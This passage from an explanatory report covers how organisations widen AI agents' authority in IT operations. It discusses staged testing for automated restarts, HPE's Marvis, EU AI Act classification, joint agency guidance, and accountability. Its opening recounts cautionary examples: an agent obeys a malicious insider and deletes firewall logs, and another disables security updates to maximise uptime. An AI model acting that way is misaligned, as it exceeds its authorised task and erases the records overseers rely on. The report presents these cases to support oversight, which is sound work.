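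In one example from the joint guidance, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow both. If the company had authorised the agent only to install approved patches, it could not have deleted the logs. In another example, an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots.

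Zhao and colleagues list six questions that a review should answer before it raises a system's authority. For the restart, the answers might be:

1. **Which objects and times support each claim?** The memory readings of the affected copy over the last ten minutes.
2. **Which tools can the agent call?** The memory readings, the health tests and a restart program.
3. **Which of these change the service?** Only the restart program.
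4. **How does the agent express doubt or decline to act?** It returns "no action" and calls an engineer if readings are missing.
5. **What confirms recovery, and what triggers a rollback?** The copy must pass a health test within two minutes. Otherwise its traffic stays on the other copies.
6. **Which level of testing supports the request?** For execution with notice, 300 approved restarts in production.

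Under Zhao and colleagues' rules, a claim about a system can't go beyond the most demanding setting in which someone has tested it. Six hundred perfect proposals in shadow mode therefore support letting the system give advice, but not letting it act unattended.

The answers also determine what the team has to recheck after a change.

| What changes | What may no longer hold | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
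| The model | The choice of when to restart and which copy | Replay past incidents, then return to shadow mode |
| The service or network | That copies are stateless and interchangeable | The preconditions, the minimum number of copies, and the map of dependencies |
| The runbook | That past cases resemble new ones | The cases that the new wording adds |
| The monitoring | That 90% means what it did before | Old and new readings, side by side |
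| The restart program or its permissions | That the command does what the engineers approved | A test system, then the approval stage |

Changes to the service are probably the easiest to miss. Suppose the developers speed up the payment service by keeping customers' shopping baskets in memory. The model, the runbook and the restart program have not changed, but every restart now empties some baskets. The long record of harmless restarts comes from before the change, so it no longer shows that a restart is safe.

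A runbook change may require shadow mode only for the cases it adds. If the team lowers the memory limit from 90% to 80%, the old record still covers copies above 90%, so only those between 80% and 90% need to go through shadow mode.

Zhao and colleagues want the answers to be machine-readable where possible, because permissions, tools and ownership change faster than a model's instructions. A program could then suspend the restart as soon as one of the answers changed. They would also turn every incident with a confirmed cause into a regression test, a past case that a new version must handle correctly before the team trusts it.

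### HPE's Marvis

Marvis, an assistant for managing business networks, is a commercial example. HPE, which sells computing and network equipment, acquired it by buying Juniper Networks. According to HPE, customers can act on Marvis's recommendations themselves or permit it to fix issues automatically.

Juniper Networks' *Accelerating the journey to self-driving networks with new agentic AI-native capabilities* lists actions that a customer can permit Marvis to take, including correcting the settings of a VLAN (a separate virtual network on shared equipment), shutting down a port to break a loop, and upgrading devices that do not comply with policy. Marvis checks the result of each action and logs it, whether Marvis or a person started the action.

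These actions need separate records because they can fail in different ways. Shutting down the wrong port could disconnect everyone who depends on it, and a bad upgrade may be hard to reverse. HPE extends its networks' autonomy by type of task, so one product can be at several stages at once. A May 2026 release added autonomous actions for capacity and radio optimisation, security, and users' roaming problems. HPE (2026) later announced that Marvis can fix stuck ports and conflicting addresses alone, but that it guides IT staff on problems with DNS or secure access. The customer's organisation can also set policies that require an operator's approval.

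Juniper describes customers widening Marvis's authority as they gain confidence in it, but that confidence can exceed what the evidence supports. An engineer who has watched 30 good repairs in a row may feel sure of the system, yet by the 3/*n* bound its failure rate could still plausibly be 10%. Instead of relying on confidence, the customer could use Marvis's log to count successes and failures for each action.

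HPE's overall figures are less useful for this decision. Rami Rahim, who runs its networking business, says in Techzine's *HPE Networking firmly takes the wheel of the self-driving network* that robots proactively address about 70% to 80% of all tickets. That is a share of requests for help, not of outages or network changes. "Address" could mean that Marvis made the repair, or that it found the fault and a person fixed it. If Marvis fixes a problem before anybody reports it, somebody has to estimate whether there would have been a ticket.

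Sudheer Matta, who leads the company's network products, told Techzine that "efficacy" had risen to 80%, fallen to 60% and risen again to 70%. Extending Marvis to new equipment may have brought in harder tickets, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that it got worse. Either way, an average that can move by 20 points is little help in judging whether any one repair is safe.

HPE also quotes the UK's Ministry of Justice, which says the approach helped cut service desk tickets by about 75%. The ministry also brought management of around 15,000 devices in-house, which may account for some of the reduction. A customer could see a similar fall without letting Marvis make any changes by itself.

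### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on how to apply the list. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the digital infrastructure entry applies only if the organisation using the system is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one cloud provider and not at another.

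Under the draft's narrow interpretation of "safety", the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks of physical harm or property damage. The European Commission's example for digital infrastructure is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The draft excludes AI that manages trouble tickets, optimises a network, predicts its load or helps staff use a technical guide. It also excludes tools used solely for cybersecurity. On this reading, software that restarts payment copies, disables faulty links or corrects VLANs would probably fall outside the entry.

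Some operations tools are more likely to count as high-risk. The draft guidelines cover systems that control or supervise another system with a safety function, so an agent that can reconfigure a fire alarm controller might qualify. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that the AI Act's definition of a safety component also includes systems whose failure would endanger people or property, whatever their purpose. That definition could include software that adjusts a data centre's cooling to save energy, if its failure could cause a fire.

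Whether a system is classed as high-risk depends more on what it protects than on whether a person approves its actions. McCann FitzGerald lists anomaly detection used to monitor critical functions of an electricity grid as high-risk, but excludes a system that optimises a telecom network. Authority still matters in some examples, such as traffic software, which is high-risk if it adjusts the lights but not if it only analyses traffic flow.

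Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 does not require people to approve every action, so a closed loop with competent supervisors and a working stop control could in principle comply.

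Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains how the Act divides duties between providers and deployers. The provider, usually the developer, has to manage the product's risks, document it, and have it assessed before selling it or putting it into service. The deployer, the organisation that uses it, has to assign competent people to oversee it. A deployer can take on the provider's duties by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. An operations team that connected a general agent to its fire alarms could therefore have both sets of duties.

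These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the Parliament has since updated, gives late technical standards as one reason. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by August 2030. Replacing the model inside a controller might count as a significant change. The guidelines could also change, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that even the final version will not be binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

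### Official guidance on agents

Government cyber security agencies recommend caution for a much wider range of systems. The US agency CISA (2026) released joint guidance with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom on 1 May 2026. The guidance is meant for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, and mainly concerns agents built on language models.

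The agencies recommend using such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. For suitable tasks, their advice resembles the staged path, in that an organisation should increase an agent's access in phases, evaluate it continuously, and reduce its autonomy after failures. In uncertain situations the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions to repetitive work, including eliminating it, which for the payment service could mean fixing the memory leak.

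The guidance, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, recommends human approval where "the cost of error is high, such as system resets". Read literally, this could rule out unattended restarts. But the stated reason is the harm an error would cause, and an unnecessary restart of one interchangeable copy does little harm. Restarting the only login server could do much more. A company that relies on this distinction should write down its reasons, because an auditor may read "system resets" more broadly.

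The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Like any panel of AI judges, the agents provide much less protection when they make the same mistake.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a standard for Australian government agencies, allows either a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person approves actions, or a "human on the loop", which usually means that a person monitors the system and can intervene. The second arrangement is close to execution with notice. The addendum also calls for real-time monitoring and a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. An agency that allowed unattended restarts would therefore still need somebody to monitor the loop, even if nobody read about each restart.

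### Who answers for an unattended change?

When a system restarts a service by itself at 3 a.m., nobody on duty has made the decision. Zhao and colleagues say the organisation remains responsible. The joint guidance recommends that the organisation's policies define legal accountability and identify who owns the risk.

A company can name the people responsible when it grants the authority. For the restart, the head of the payment team could accept the risk to the service, while the team that maintains the restart program answers for whether it works as described. The on-call engineer is responsible for responding to the notice, but should not have to answer for a restart that finished before the notice arrived.

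A supplier may share the responsibility. HPE says that its guardrails keep customers "firmly in control", so a customer who has enabled an action will find it hard to blame HPE for the decision to use it. If Marvis shuts down a port other than the one it reported, the customer has a better case against HPE. The contract will often determine who pays. The AI Act's division of duties helps little here because most operations tools probably fall outside its high-risk category.

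All of this depends on the company being able to establish what happened. The agencies warn that when several agents contribute to a decision, scattered logs can make it hard to tell which one caused the error. If an agent uses an engineer's account, its changes will be logged as the engineer's. The agencies therefore recommend giving each agent its own identity and no write access to the logs. If each log entry also cites the grant that permitted the action, an investigator can find who signed that grant.
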